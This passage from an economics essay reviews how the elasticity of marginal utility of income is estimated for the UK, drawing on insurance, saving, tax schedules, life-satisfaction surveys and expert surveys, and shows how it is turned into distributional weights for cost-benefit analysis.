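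In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) fitted this model to British figures for national wealth and for insurance other than life and health cover. They had no data on how much wealth people insure, so they assumed that claims are a constant fraction, *q*, of the insured amount. Total claims are then qW − (q/η)λW. They estimated q at 0.00595 and −q/η at −0.00272, which gives η = 2.19.

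The estimate is based on only about ten observations, and it is valid only if buyers know their chances of a loss and can choose how much cover they want. Freeman and Groom point out that people's finances, the design of contracts, poor information and misjudgement also affect what they buy. Someone who greatly overestimates the risk of a flood may buy a lot of cover without being especially cautious. An earlier British estimate by Szpiro and a colleague, using national income in place of wealth, was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 3.95.

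### Saving over time

A household that saves gives up spending now for spending later. An extra pound spent this year is worth u′(c₁), where c₁ is this year's spending. If the household saves the pound at interest rate *r*, it has 1 + *r* pounds next year, each worth βu′(c₂), where β is slightly below 1 if people are impatient. A household that has planned well can't gain by moving another pound from one year to the other, so the two values must be equal. With constant η this gives

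(c₂/c₁)^η = β(1 + r)

or, approximately, growth in spending = (r − δ)/η, where δ is the rate of impatience. When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, spending should therefore grow faster by 1/η points. People with a high η want to spend about the same every year, and a better return on savings does little to change their plans.

Groom and Maddison used quarterly data from 1975 to early 2011 to compare growth in British spending per head, excluding durable goods such as cars, with the Bank of England's interest rate after inflation. The coefficient on the interest rate was 0.63. η is its inverse, about 1.6, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.99.

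The method assumes that households can borrow and lend as much as they like. A family with no savings and no access to credit spends what it earns, whatever the interest rate. Such families pull the coefficient towards zero, which raises the estimate of η, although their behaviour cannot be used to measure how fast the value of a pound falls for them. National totals also mix households of different ages and sizes. Several earlier British studies found that the relationship between interest rates and spending shifted over time, which is unsurprising given the oil shocks, very high inflation and financial deregulation of those decades. Groom and Maddison tested for such a shift in their data and found none.

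### Taxes as equal sacrifice

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that equality of taxation "means equality of sacrifice". Suppose that a government follows this principle and takes the same amount of utility from every taxpayer:

u(Y) − u(Y − T) = k

where *Y* is income before tax, *T* is the tax and *k* is the same for everyone. If a pound is worth less to the rich, they have to pay more pounds to make the same sacrifice. How many more depends on η, so an economist who knows the tax schedule can work backwards to η.

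Let *m* be the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra pound that goes in tax, and let *a* be the average rate, the share of all income that does. An extra pound of earnings would be worth Y^(−η) if there were no tax. With the tax, the earner keeps 1 − *m* of it, and each pound she keeps is worth (Y(1 − a))^(−η). For sacrifices to stay equal as income rises, these two gains must be the same. Setting them equal and simplifying gives 1 − m = (1 − a)^η, and so

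η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a)

With a marginal tax rate of 30% and an average tax rate of 20%, η = 0.357/0.223, or about 1.6. If everyone pays the same percentage of income, the two rates are equal and η = 1.

Groom and Maddison applied the formula to 134 earnings bands from nine British tax years between 2000 and 2010, counting National Insurance as a tax. They estimated η at 1.52 when weighting each band by its number of taxpayers, and at 1.27 when weighting all bands equally. Leaving out National Insurance raises the first figure to 1.63. They also calculated η for a single person on the average wage in each year from 1948 to 2007. These values averaged 1.45 and were higher just after the war.

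Some economists like this method because governments have to defend their taxes to voters, so tax rates may reflect what a society thinks about inequality. Freeman and Groom consider it more relevant to public decisions than evidence from private saving or insurance. But governments also set tax rates to raise revenue, protect incentives to work, limit avoidance and satisfy interest groups. Nobody can independently check whether governments aim for equal sacrifice, because measuring sacrifice already requires a utility function.

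If a government instead wanted the smallest *total* sacrifice and ignored incentives, it would take money from the highest incomes first, levelling them down until it had the revenue it needed. It would do this whether η was 0.5 or 3, so we could infer from its tax schedule only that η was above zero.

Hammitt adds that if taxes maximise a social welfare function, we can infer from them how much society values giving an extra pound to different people. If the society is prioritarian, we can't tell from the tax schedule how much of that value comes from the welfare the pound brings and how much from the priority given to its recipient.

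Using equal sacrifice to estimate η is also somewhat circular. Legislators who set out to equalise sacrifices would first have to decide how much less a pound matters to the rich, so at best the formula recovers what they decided.

### Pooling the estimates

Groom and Maddison combined their estimates with one that other economists had made from surveys of life satisfaction. They also included an estimate based on the demand for food, which is valid only if the enjoyment people get from food doesn't depend on what else they consume.

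| Evidence | Estimate of η | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000–2010 | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Saving | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate could be off because of chance variation in the data. Groom and Maddison gave more weight to estimates with smaller standard errors and got a combined estimate of 1.53, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 1.61. When they allowed the true value to differ between methods, they got 1.59 and a wider interval, from 1.36 to 1.83. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that all six estimates measure the same number (p = 0.076).

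The interval around 1.53 is misleadingly narrow. The recent tax estimate gets about 85% of the weight in the average because its standard error is so small. That standard error measures how closely the tax bands fit the formula, but leaves out uncertainty about whether Parliament was trying to equalise sacrifices. Without this estimate, the average is 1.60, with an interval from 1.38 to 1.82.

The test is also weaker than it looks, because very imprecise estimates are compatible with almost any common value. If we drop the food and long-run tax estimates and repeat the test on the other four, p falls to about 0.03, which most researchers would count as evidence that the methods give different results.

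Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, collected 1,711 estimates from 158 British and American studies and found an average of 1.61, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 2.05. They recommend using 1.6 and checking results at 1.2 and 2.0.

Although the collection is large, all but 20 of its estimates come from saving, so it can't show much about whether different methods agree. About 14% of the saving estimates are negative, which would mean that a pound is worth *more* to people as they get richer, and 26% are above 5. They vary this much partly because researchers usually estimate 1/η and then invert it, so a coefficient of 0.1 becomes an η of 10, and a coefficient of −0.1 becomes −10.

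The average also varies between groups of studies. Acland and Greenberg report 1.66 for saving, 1.21 for consumer demand and 1.46 for the seven studies that used other methods. The average is 1.72 for the United States and 1.34 for the UK. Studies from the twentieth century average 1.89 and later ones 1.11. None of these differences was statistically significant when Acland and Greenberg tested them together, which they took as a reason for some confidence in 1.61. But a test can also miss real differences when the data are noisy. The gap between older and newer studies matters in practice, because the policy with three income groups fails at 1.61 and passes at 1.11.

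Choices about the risk of death suggest an even lower η. Economists summarize these choices with the value of a statistical life, the total amount people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. In a standard model of such choices, η can't be higher than the percentage by which this value rises when income rises by 1%. Acland and Greenberg cite an average of about 0.6 for that percentage, well below most estimates of η. They set the result aside because the model reduces people's complicated feelings about death to expected utility from wealth. This criticism is fair, but the insurance estimates also depend on expected utility.

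### Hammitt's objection

Better data might narrow the range of these estimates, but Hammitt argued in January 2026 that no amount of data on gambles or saving could show how much welfare a pound brings, even to one person. He calls inferring this from people's caution about risk "logically flawed".

The woman in the earlier example would exchange an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 for £40,000. Economists call £40,000 her certainty equivalent for the gamble. If we knew her certainty equivalent for every gamble, and knew that she prefers a larger sure income to a smaller one, we could predict all her choices among gambles, because she would pick the one with the highest certainty equivalent.

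Now suppose we want to measure her welfare. We can give each gamble the welfare of its certainty equivalent, and any measure that rises with income will then put the gambles in the right order. Here are three:

| Welfare from a sure income *y* | Welfare of the gamble | Average welfare of its two outcomes | Value of an extra pound when income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 40,000 | 50,000 | Unchanged |
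| ln *y* | 10.6 | 10.6 | Halves |
| −100,000/*y* | −2.5 | −3.1 | Falls to a quarter |

All three are consistent with all her choices. If the logarithm is right, she cares only about average welfare. If the first line is right, a pound does her as much good when she is rich as when she is poor, and she turns down gambles because she dislikes risk itself, giving up 10,000 units of average welfare to avoid it. If the last line is right, the value of money falls so quickly as she gets richer that refusing anything below £40,000 makes her somewhat risk-seeking about her own welfare.

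This is consistent with the earlier result that choices between gambles leave only functions of the form *a* + *bu*. That result is about functions whose *average* predicts a person's choices, and here the logarithm is the only such function apart from changes of zero and unit. Hammitt argues that the person's choices don't show that welfare is one of these functions. Other theories of choice under risk, such as prospect theory, also assign a certainty equivalent to each gamble and leave open how welfare rises with sure income.

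He makes the same argument about saving. Suppose someone plans her spending over two years, c₁ and c₂, as if to maximise ln c₁ + ln c₂, which corresponds to η = 1 with no impatience or interest. She would make the same plans if her welfare over the two years were √(c₁c₂), because that rises whenever the sum of the logarithms does. But if she spends the same amount each year, √(c₁c₂) equals her yearly spending, so an extra pound a year adds as much to her welfare on £80,000 as it does on £20,000. We can therefore infer from her plans what a pound this year is worth to her compared with a pound next year in the same life, but not what it would be worth to her in a much poorer life, which is the kind of comparison needed for the three income groups.

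Robbins and Jevons doubted that utility could be compared between people. Many economists respond by assuming that everyone has the same utility function, but this doesn't address Hammitt's doubt, which is about the shape of that function.

One could ask the woman whether going from £20,000 to £25,000 would improve her life more than going from £40,000 to £50,000. If her answers to many such questions were consistent, they would yield a cardinal scale. But as Hammitt notes, they would reflect her judgement rather than her choices, because nobody can choose between two changes that start from different incomes.

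### The Bernoulli assumption

A further assumption, named after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, would make the estimates from gambles usable. It says that people who choose in their own interest judge gambles by average *welfare*, so they neither avoid nor seek risks to their welfare. Bernoulli had explained caution in 1738 by supposing that an extra coin matters less to a richer man. If the assumption holds, only the logarithm, among the three measures in the table, fits the woman's choices, and her caution about money shows how fast the value of extra money falls as she gets richer.

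Broome and Adler both defend this assumption, though Hammitt explains that they use it differently. Broome makes it part of his definition of an amount of welfare. Adler treats it as a claim that a scale based on a person's choices between gambles will match one based on direct judgements about which changes are larger.

There is some reason to infer the value of extra income from people's choices about risk. A person who prefers £45,000 for certain to an even chance of £20,000 or £80,000 would probably explain that dropping to £20,000 would hurt her more than rising to £80,000 would help, which is a claim about the value of money at different incomes. She might also want to avoid the worry of waiting for the result and any regret afterwards, but if the measure of her welfare includes these too, it's hard to see what else she would be avoiding by refusing the gamble.

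But she might reply that she will live through only one of the outcomes, not the average, and wants to make sure it isn't a terrible one. That doesn't seem irrational. If it isn't, her caution reflects both the falling value of extra money and a separate concern about bad outcomes, so η estimated from insurance choices will overstate how quickly the value of extra money falls.

Broome avoids this objection by treating the assumption as a definition, which no evidence can refute. But an official still needs a reason to add up welfare defined this way. If "welfare" includes a person's attitude to gambling, someone may reasonably ask why that attitude should affect who pays for a bypass.

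Hammitt finds this consequence perverse. Suppose two neighbours have the same income and tastes except that one hates gambling. Under the Bernoulli assumption, the value of a pound must fall at different rates for them as their incomes rise, and an analyst must allow for this even when a policy involves no risk. A defender of the assumption can answer that the neighbour's dislike of gambling is a sign of how much money matters to him at different incomes, so the analyst is right to use it. This is a good answer if the Bernoulli assumption is true, but it gives no independent reason to believe the assumption.

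Estimates based on saving need a similar assumption, that lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare in each year, perhaps with later years counting for less. If this is false, people might spread their spending evenly because they like a steady life, rather than because an extra pound adds less to their welfare in a year when they spend more.

### What agreement between methods would show

The best empirical argument for these assumptions is that the methods give similar estimates of η, about 1.5. Groom and Maddison describe their estimates as "non-identical quintuplets". This similarity would be odd if people's caution, their saving and the taxes they vote for had nothing to do with how much extra money benefits them. The simplest explanation would be that all three depend on a single real quantity. Harsanyi defended comparisons between people with the same kind of reasoning.

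How impressive this is depends on how much the estimates could have differed. Each formula gives a value of η whether or not its assumptions are true, and for ordinary behaviour that value is often between 1 and 3. For example, an average tax rate of 20% implies an η of 1.3 if the marginal rate is 25%, and 1.9 if it is 35%. Any country with a moderately progressive income tax will therefore get a value between 1 and 3, whatever its reasons for choosing those taxes. Estimates for 20 rich countries run from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria. Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer made the same criticism of estimates from the demand for food. They expected values between 1 and 3 even if the method's central assumption was false, because the formula roughly divides one ordinary feature of demand by another.

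The two estimates that matter most for the Bernoulli assumption do not agree very well. The estimate from life satisfaction, the closest thing in Groom and Maddison's set to a direct measure of welfare, is 1.32, while the estimate from insurance is 2.19. The gap is nearly three times its standard error and in the direction expected if people dislike risk for its own sake. Both methods have serious faults, so the gap hardly refutes the assumption. A 2009 survey by Giles Atkinson and colleagues found much larger gaps when it asked people separately about risk, inequality and spending over time. The typical answers implied an η of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality and almost 9 for spending over time.

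So the agreement is weak evidence for a single quantity, and much of it may come from the formulas. Even perfect agreement between saving and insurance would only make Hammitt's alternative less simple. It would not rule the alternative out, because people could dislike uneven spending and risky incomes equally for reasons unrelated to how much good a pound does them.

This matters for who should choose η. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (2023), Acland and Greenberg argue that weighting pounds by their marginal utility only corrects a bias in how cost-benefit analysis measures welfare. They would leave this weighting to analysts, and leave any further priority for the poor to elected officials, because that is a moral judgement. They concede that no measure of welfare is comparable between people, but in the meta-analysis they say they take the standard economic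 models at face value, as policy analysis generally does.

Hammitt concludes that analysts have to choose weights by judgement, although evidence can inform the choice. If he is right, the part of the work that Acland and Greenberg regard as technical also involves judgement. Officials could still decide separately how much priority to give the poor, but they would also need to know what the analyst had assumed about risk and time.

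Freeman and Groom take a position between the two. They accept that the British evidence supports an η above 1, and they use estimates from saving and insurance mainly as a check, because these reflect private attitudes to time and risk. They recommend an η of 1.25, "a deliberate social calibration" that is below the pooled estimate.

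## Estimating it from surveys of the public and of experts

Choices and taxes give only indirect evidence of how much good an extra pound does, so some economists use surveys instead. They ask members of the public how satisfied they are with their lives, or how much it matters to help people who are worse off, and they ask experts which value of η a government should use. Economists often list the results side by side as estimates of η, although the questions are about different things.

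### Reading η from life satisfaction

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of OECD governments now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The usual scale runs from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Richer people give higher answers on average, but each extra pound is associated with a smaller rise at higher incomes. If the answers measure welfare, η describes how quickly that rise shrinks as income grows.

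Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated it from about 212,000 answers in six large surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They assumed that a person's answer, *h*, depends on household income, *y*, in this way:

h = b × (y^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) + other influences + error

The other influences include age, sex, education, marital status and work, and *b* measures how strongly satisfaction responds to income. They tried values of η from 0 to 3 to find the one that best fitted the answers.

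The best estimate was between 1.19 and 1.34 in every survey, and 1.26 for all six together, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 1.37. For Britain it was 1.30. A second method, which uses only the order of the answers and estimates the spacing between them, gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.65, so the policy with three income groups could pass or fail. Groom and Maddison later pooled the 1.32 figure with their own.

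Cheerful people may earn more, which would make income seem to affect happiness more than it does. To check this, Layard and colleagues followed the same people over several years in Germany and Britain. The estimated effect of income was smaller, but the curve had much the same shape. They studied only people aged 30 to 55, because income in a single year is a good guide to usual income at those ages. They also left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for someone with their characteristics, because they believed many of these figures were errors or temporary. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the very poor and the very rich.

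Since this method doesn't use choices, it avoids Hammitt's objection that choices between gambles can't show how much welfare a pound brings. But Hammitt points out that it needs two strong assumptions, that each step on the scale stands for the same amount of welfare wherever it comes and that a step means the same for everybody. He adds, citing Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, that people may be rating different periods. A student on £12,000 who expects a good career might be rating her whole life, while her neighbour rates the past month.

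### Does everyone use the scale in the same way?

Layard and colleagues defend the assumption that people use the scale in the same way by pointing out that people's answers correlate with ratings by their friends, and even by strangers, and with activity in the parts of the brain linked to good and bad feelings. The answers also help predict who will leave a job or a marriage. This is good evidence that they contain real information about welfare. It doesn't show that two people who both answer 7 are equally well off, or that going from 4 to 5 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9, since answers on an unevenly spaced scale would also rise with welfare.

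Differences in how people use the scale don't bias the estimate if they are unrelated to income. Danes may give higher answers than Poles at every level of welfare, for instance, but the method compares people only with others in the same country and year. Bias can arise if richer people use the scale differently from poorer ones. They may expect more from life, and give a 7 to a life they would once have rated 8. If expectations rise by the same amount with every doubling of income, a logarithmic curve stays logarithmic and η is still 1. If they rise by more per doubling among the rich, satisfaction levels off sooner than welfare does, and the estimate of η is too high.

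Researchers can look for differences in how people use the scale by having everyone rate the same imaginary lives. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) described the careers, relationships and physical fitness of five imaginary people and asked respondents to guess how satisfied each would be. Two respondents who give the same life different scores may be using the scale differently, but they may also disagree about how good that life is, so even this check isn't conclusive.

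### What uneven steps would do to η

In the German data, Layard and colleagues found that income has to quadruple to raise satisfaction by about one point. Suppose that answers rise with the logarithm of income at that rate. Then η is 1 if all steps on the satisfaction scale contain equal amounts of welfare, and 1 − 0.7 ln *r* if each step contains *r* times as much welfare as the step below it.

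| Welfare in each step compared with the one below | Welfare in the step from 9 to 10 compared with 0 to 1 | η |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 1 |
| 1.1 times | 2.4 times | 0.93 |
| 1.5 times | 38 times | 0.72 |
| 2 times | 512 times | 0.51 |

Slightly uneven steps change η very little. For η to be zero, meaning that a pound did as much good for the rich as for the poor, the top step would have to contain more than 300,000 times as much welfare as the bottom one. This is because rich and poor people are, on average, close together on the scale, so comparing them uses only a short stretch of it.

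Layard and colleagues had grounds to suspect that the steps on the satisfaction scale were uneven. When psychologists asked people to rate the length of noises from 1 to 7, the ratings bunched the longer noises together, but when people could use any number they liked, their ratings were roughly proportional to the true lengths. To test for similar bunching in satisfaction ratings, Layard and colleagues used the just noticeable difference, the unit Ng proposed for comparing people. If every step contains the same number of noticeable differences, a person's answers should vary from year to year by the same amount at every point on the scale. In Germany the unexplained variation was smaller near the top, which suggests that the top steps contain more welfare than the lower ones.

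They corrected η for this from 1.26 to 1.24, but the correction looks too small. By their formula, it should equal the rate at which the variation shrinks, 0.153 per point, times the effect of log income on satisfaction, which they give as 0.55 and 0.7 for Germany. The product is between 0.08 and 0.11, in line with the 0.09 from another of their tests on the same survey. That would put η between 1.15 and 1.18. The difference is trivial for most purposes, but the policy with three income groups fails at 1.24 and just passes at 1.18.

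Other evidence suggests that the steps on the scale are equal. Layard and Oparina cite a 2008 study by Krueger and Schkade, who questioned people twice and found errors of similar size all along the scale.

### Bond and Lang's reversal

Bond and Lang (2014) make a more radical criticism in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*. They argue that even if everyone reports happiness honestly and uses the scale in the same way, the answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

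Suppose happiness varies continuously, and people call themselves "very happy" when theirs is above some cut-off. In one of their examples, two groups answer like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. We can measure by how much if we set the lower cut-off at 0 and the upper one at 1, and assume that happiness in each group follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The percentages then determine both curves. Group A has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.59. Group B has an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because B is more spread out, it also has a larger share of people at the very bottom, below any level under about −0.16.

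These numbers preserve the order of people's happiness, but so would many others. We could replace each level *X* with −e^(−cX), where *c* is any positive number. Everyone keeps the same place in the order, but differences between unhappy people become larger relative to differences between happy people. If a group had average μ and standard deviation σ, its new average is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

As *c* increases, the term containing σ² grows faster than the term containing μ, so the more spread-out group eventually has the lower average. In the example, A overtakes B once *c* is above about 1.75. If the group with the lower average had been the more spread out, replacing *X* with e^(cX) would have reversed the ranking. This kind of relabelling can't reverse the result if both groups have exactly the same spread, but real groups almost never do. In the journal version of the paper, Bond and Lang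 (2019) examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a particular curve.

The argument also casts doubt on the estimate of η, which depends on how far apart the scale puts people with different incomes. Bond and Lang see two possible solutions. Researchers could tie the scale to an outcome such as the risk of suicide, but another outcome might produce a different scale. Or they could agree on which curves are plausible, but Bond and Lang warn that people's opinions about this are likely to depend on what they already believe about the marginal utility of income, which is what Layard and colleagues set out to measure.

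### How uneven are the steps in practice?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal may be possible but very unlikely. They derive a test of whether any relabelling could reverse a given result, and show that reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. In the example above, with *c* at 1.75, moving from 0 to 1 has to count for nearly six times as much as moving from 1 to 2. Kaiser and Vendrik argue from research in economics and psychology that people use such scales in roughly equal steps.

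Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur later tested this in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They told a random subset of respondents to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. They also studied how people report their height and weight, which have known units. They found consistent evidence that people do not use scales in exactly equal steps. Layard and Oparina take some comfort from another of the paper's results, that people give similar answers when they mark a point on a continuous line instead of picking a number. But a line also has two ends, so people may bunch their answers near the top of both the line and the numbered scale.

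Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone can't show how welfare is spaced along the scale. But the resulting error in η depends on how uneven the steps are, and nobody has shown that they are nearly uneven enough to cause a large one. If neighbouring steps differ by 10% or less, the error is below 0.1. It is less certain that the rich and the poor use the scale in the same way, because the evidence about equal steps doesn't address that.

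This method comes closest of all to measuring welfare itself, but only if welfare consists in satisfaction, or satisfaction is at least a good sign of it. Layard and Oparina acknowledge that this assumption is contested. For example, a man who gives up an easy life to finish a difficult book may report less satisfaction and still think he chose the better life.

### The leaky bucket

Economists also ask people what they think is fair. A common method is named after Arthur Okun, an American economist who compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Respondents say how much of the money could leak away before they would oppose the transfer.

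Layard and Oparina report that studies of this kind usually imply an exponent on income, the counterpart of η, between 0.1 and 0.5. At those values, respondents would accept a transfer from one household to another with half its income only if no more than about 7% to 29% of the money leaked away. In other studies, respondents choose between two imaginary societies, one with a higher average income and the other with less inequality. Their answers imply exponents from 1 to over 3, which would allow a leak of 50% to almost 90%. The policy with three income groups passes easily with an exponent of 0.5 but fails badly with an exponent of 3.

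The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. A leaky-bucket question involves taking money from a particular person and wasting some of it, and a respondent may object to the taking or the waste whatever she believes about welfare. When she compares whole societies, nobody loses anything, but she may imagine where she herself would end up, and her answer would then partly reflect caution about her own prospects.

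Even a perfectly consistent answer would combine the respondent's belief about how much a pound benefits a poorer household with her view of that household's moral claim to it. If she is guessing at the benefit, her guess is no better evidence of it than anyone else's.

### The British public's view of who should come first

Layard and Oparina tried to isolate the moral part by asking about life satisfaction instead of income. They had the polling company YouGov question 2,068 people, a representative sample of UK adults, in August 2025. Respondents rated their own lives from 0 to 10 and learned how the population as a whole answers. The next question told them that helping someone move from 2 to 3 was worth 100, and asked how important it was, from 0 to 100, to help someone up each of the later steps. These are the median answers:

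| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

A utilitarian who thought the steps were equal would have answered 100 every time. Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with the prioritarian formula, in which an extra point for someone at level *U* has a value proportional to U^(−γ) (they write α for γ). They estimated γ at 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013, which is close to adding up the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

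Such weights can change which policy ranks higher. In their example, one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 in life satisfaction, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Most analysts who put a price on life satisfaction value each point equally, so they would choose the second. With the public's weights, the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

The small standard error leaves out several larger uncertainties. With other reasonable ways of treating the data, Layard and Oparina get values from 0.39 to 0.62. The question was also hard to understand. About 21% of respondents said it made no sense to them, and their answers give a γ of −0.10, because many chose the same number for every step. Among the 27% who said it made complete sense, γ was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate how much the public cares about inequality. They may be right,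 but the people who found the question clear were also more educated, so the others might have answered differently even if they had understood it.

Opinions also differed between groups. γ was about 0.5 among people who rated their own lives at 7 or below, compared with 0.14 among those who gave themselves 10. It was 0.55 among adults under 35 and 0.36 among those aged 55 and over. Respondents with household incomes above £60,000 were slightly more averse to inequality than those with incomes below £20,000.

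The design has its own weaknesses. Because the scale stopped at 100, respondents could not say that a later step mattered more than the one from 2 to 3, so mistakes and careless answers tend to look like concern for the worst off. The exponent also depends on where the scale starts. If the same ladder ran from 1 to 11, identical answers would give a γ of about 0.58. Layard and Oparina also told respondents to rely on their own understanding of each level. Someone who thinks that going from 2 to 3 improves a life more than going from 9 to 10 will value the lower step more even if she is a strict utilitarian. The result therefore measures moral priority only if people see the steps as equal, which the estimates of η also require.

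Estimates vary as much between methods here as they do for income. Cooper and colleagues offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. Layard and Oparina calculate from the answers that if moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13, depending on how the answers are combined. In Layard and Oparina's own survey, it is worth more than 50. The gambles imply a γ of roughly 2 to 3, but people's answers also reflect their attitudes to risk.

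A γ of 0.48 would matter little for policies that mainly affect incomes. Suppose the richest households in the three-group example average 7.5 on the scale and the poorest 6.5, in line with the German finding that a fourfold difference in income goes with about one point. The public's priority for the worse off then raises the value of a pound to the poorest, relative to the richest, by only about 7%, while an η of 1.26 already makes that pound worth nearly six times as much. Priority would matter far more for policies aimed at people who are miserable for reasons other than low income, since income and satisfaction are only weakly correlated.

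Layard and Oparina say that how much priority to give the worse off is an ethical question with no scientific answer. Their survey records the public's moral opinions. A government may have democratic reasons to follow those opinions, and these reasons would be just as strong if the opinions were wrong.

### What experts recommend

Expert surveys usually ask about η as part of a question about how much less to count future benefits. The standard formula for the yearly discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is the rate for pure impatience and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. If future people are richer, an extra pound will do them less good, and η determines how much less. Experts who answer this question are comparing generations, and may never have considered what their answer implies for comparing two households in the same town.

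In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of about 200 economists who work on discounting. Freeman and Groom report that the average recommended η was 1.35, while the median and the most common answer were both 1. Since η and δ enter the same formula, an expert who is sure what the discount rate should be can adjust either one to reach it. With growth of 2% a year, raising η from 1 to 1.5 adds one percentage point to the discount rate.

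Frikk Nesje and colleagues asked philosophers similar questions in 2023. The often-quoted median of 1.25 for η comes from a question in which the philosophers chose η and δ together for a model of climate and the economy. The middle choice combined an η of 1.25 with a δ of 0.075%. When the philosophers could name any value for δ, their median was zero. One respondent complained that the survey offered only different versions of utilitarianism, although there were attractive alternatives.

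Freeman and Groom ran their own survey for the Treasury review in early 2026. Anyone could take part, and they advertised it through universities, professional societies and social media. The link was opened 404 times, but only about 68 people recommended values for the formula. About four fifths of the respondents had their highest qualification in economics. The median η was 1. It was 1.4 among about nine specialists whom Freeman and Groom had invited to advise them, though one or two different answers could have changed that figure.

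The survey's introduction also told respondents that the government currently uses an η of 1. Two thirds of those who answered said that the official values of η, δ and growth should change, but the median recommendation for η was still 1. Some comments suggest how this happened. One respondent called η "a rather arbitrary number" and advised leaving it at 1 because changing it would cause trouble elsewhere in the formula. Another wanted 1.5 and cited Groom and Maddison's estimates. A third respondent defended the official value of δ because it was the median in Drupp's survey.

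These are sensible ways for a busy professional to answer, but they mean the surveys largely record professional habit. If experts take their numbers from published estimates and earlier surveys of experts, agreement between them adds little to the evidence they all started from. Freeman and Groom say that experts provide evidence and argument rather than political authority, and they cite the philosophers' 1.25 as one of several supports for their own recommendation. Even a single survey can support either decision, since the policy with three income groups passes at the median of Drupp's answers but fails at their average.

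## Calculating and applying distributional weights

An analyst who has settled on a value of η can turn it into distributional weights, the numbers by which she multiplies each group's gains and losses before adding them up. The standard formula is

weight = (median income / group income)^η

The distributional weight follows from the utility function with constant η, under which an extra pound is worth y^(−η) to a household with income *y*. A household's weight is this value divided by the value of an extra pound to the median household. The median household therefore has a weight of 1, while poorer households have weights above 1 and richer households have weights below 1. The weighted total is still in pounds, each worth as much as a pound to the median household.

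### The total for the three groups

In the three-group example, incomes double from one group to the next, so the weights are 2^η for the poorest households, 1 for the middle group and 1/2^η for the richest. At η = 1.3, the poorest household's £30 loss counts as about £74 and the richest household's £110 gain as about £45. The middle household's £20 gain is unchanged, so the weighted total is about −£9.

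| η | Weight on the poorest | Weight on the richest | Total for one household from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 1 | 1 | +£100 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | +£15 |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | −£5 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | −£9 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | −£17 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | −£26 |

The switching value is the η at which the verdict changes. If *w* is the weight on the poorest, the total is −30*w* + 20 + 110/*w*, which is zero when 30*w*² − 20*w* − 110 = 0. The positive solution is *w* ≈ 2.28, so η is about 1.19.

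Applying weights with η = 1 lowers the total by £85, while raising η from 1 to 1.3 lowers it by only another £24. The decision to use weights therefore affects the size of the total more than the exact exponent does, although here the exponent determines its sign. The range of values tested can also matter. Acland and Greenberg advise checking results at 1.2 and 2.0, which give totals of −£1 and about −£73, so an analyst who follows them would find that the policy fails at both. An analyst who tests values from 1 to 1.5 would find that the result depends on η.

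### Large changes and mixed groups

The formula gives every pound of a change the same weight as the first, which is accurate only for small changes. Suppose a household on £20,000 gains £10,000. At η = 1.3, the formula values this gain at about £24,600. But each extra pound does the household less good as its income rises towards £30,000, and calculating the gain from the utility function gives about £18,800. For changes this large, an analyst should use the utility function instead of the weights.

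Giving a whole group one weight causes a different error. In a group where a third of households have an income of £10,000, a third £20,000 and a third £30,000, the median is £20,000, so the group's weight at η = 1.3 is 2.46. Calculating a weight for each household instead gives a higher average, 3.33, because weights rise faster below the median than they fall above it. If everyone in the group receives the same benefit, the single weight undervalues the benefit by about a quarter.

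This matters most when the groups are places. Freeman and Groom recommend using weights to reflect differences in income between regions, and say that this works to the extent that income adequately measures what people care about in distribution. But with one weight per region, a poor family in a rich city gets the city's low weight. A region's weight may also need to change over a project's life. At η = 1.25, a region whose median income is 20% below the national figure has a weight of 1.32. If officials expect it to catch up over 20 years, they should let the weight fall to 1 over the same period. Freeman and Groom would allow this where the project is big enough to justify the effort.

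### The British exponent of 1.3

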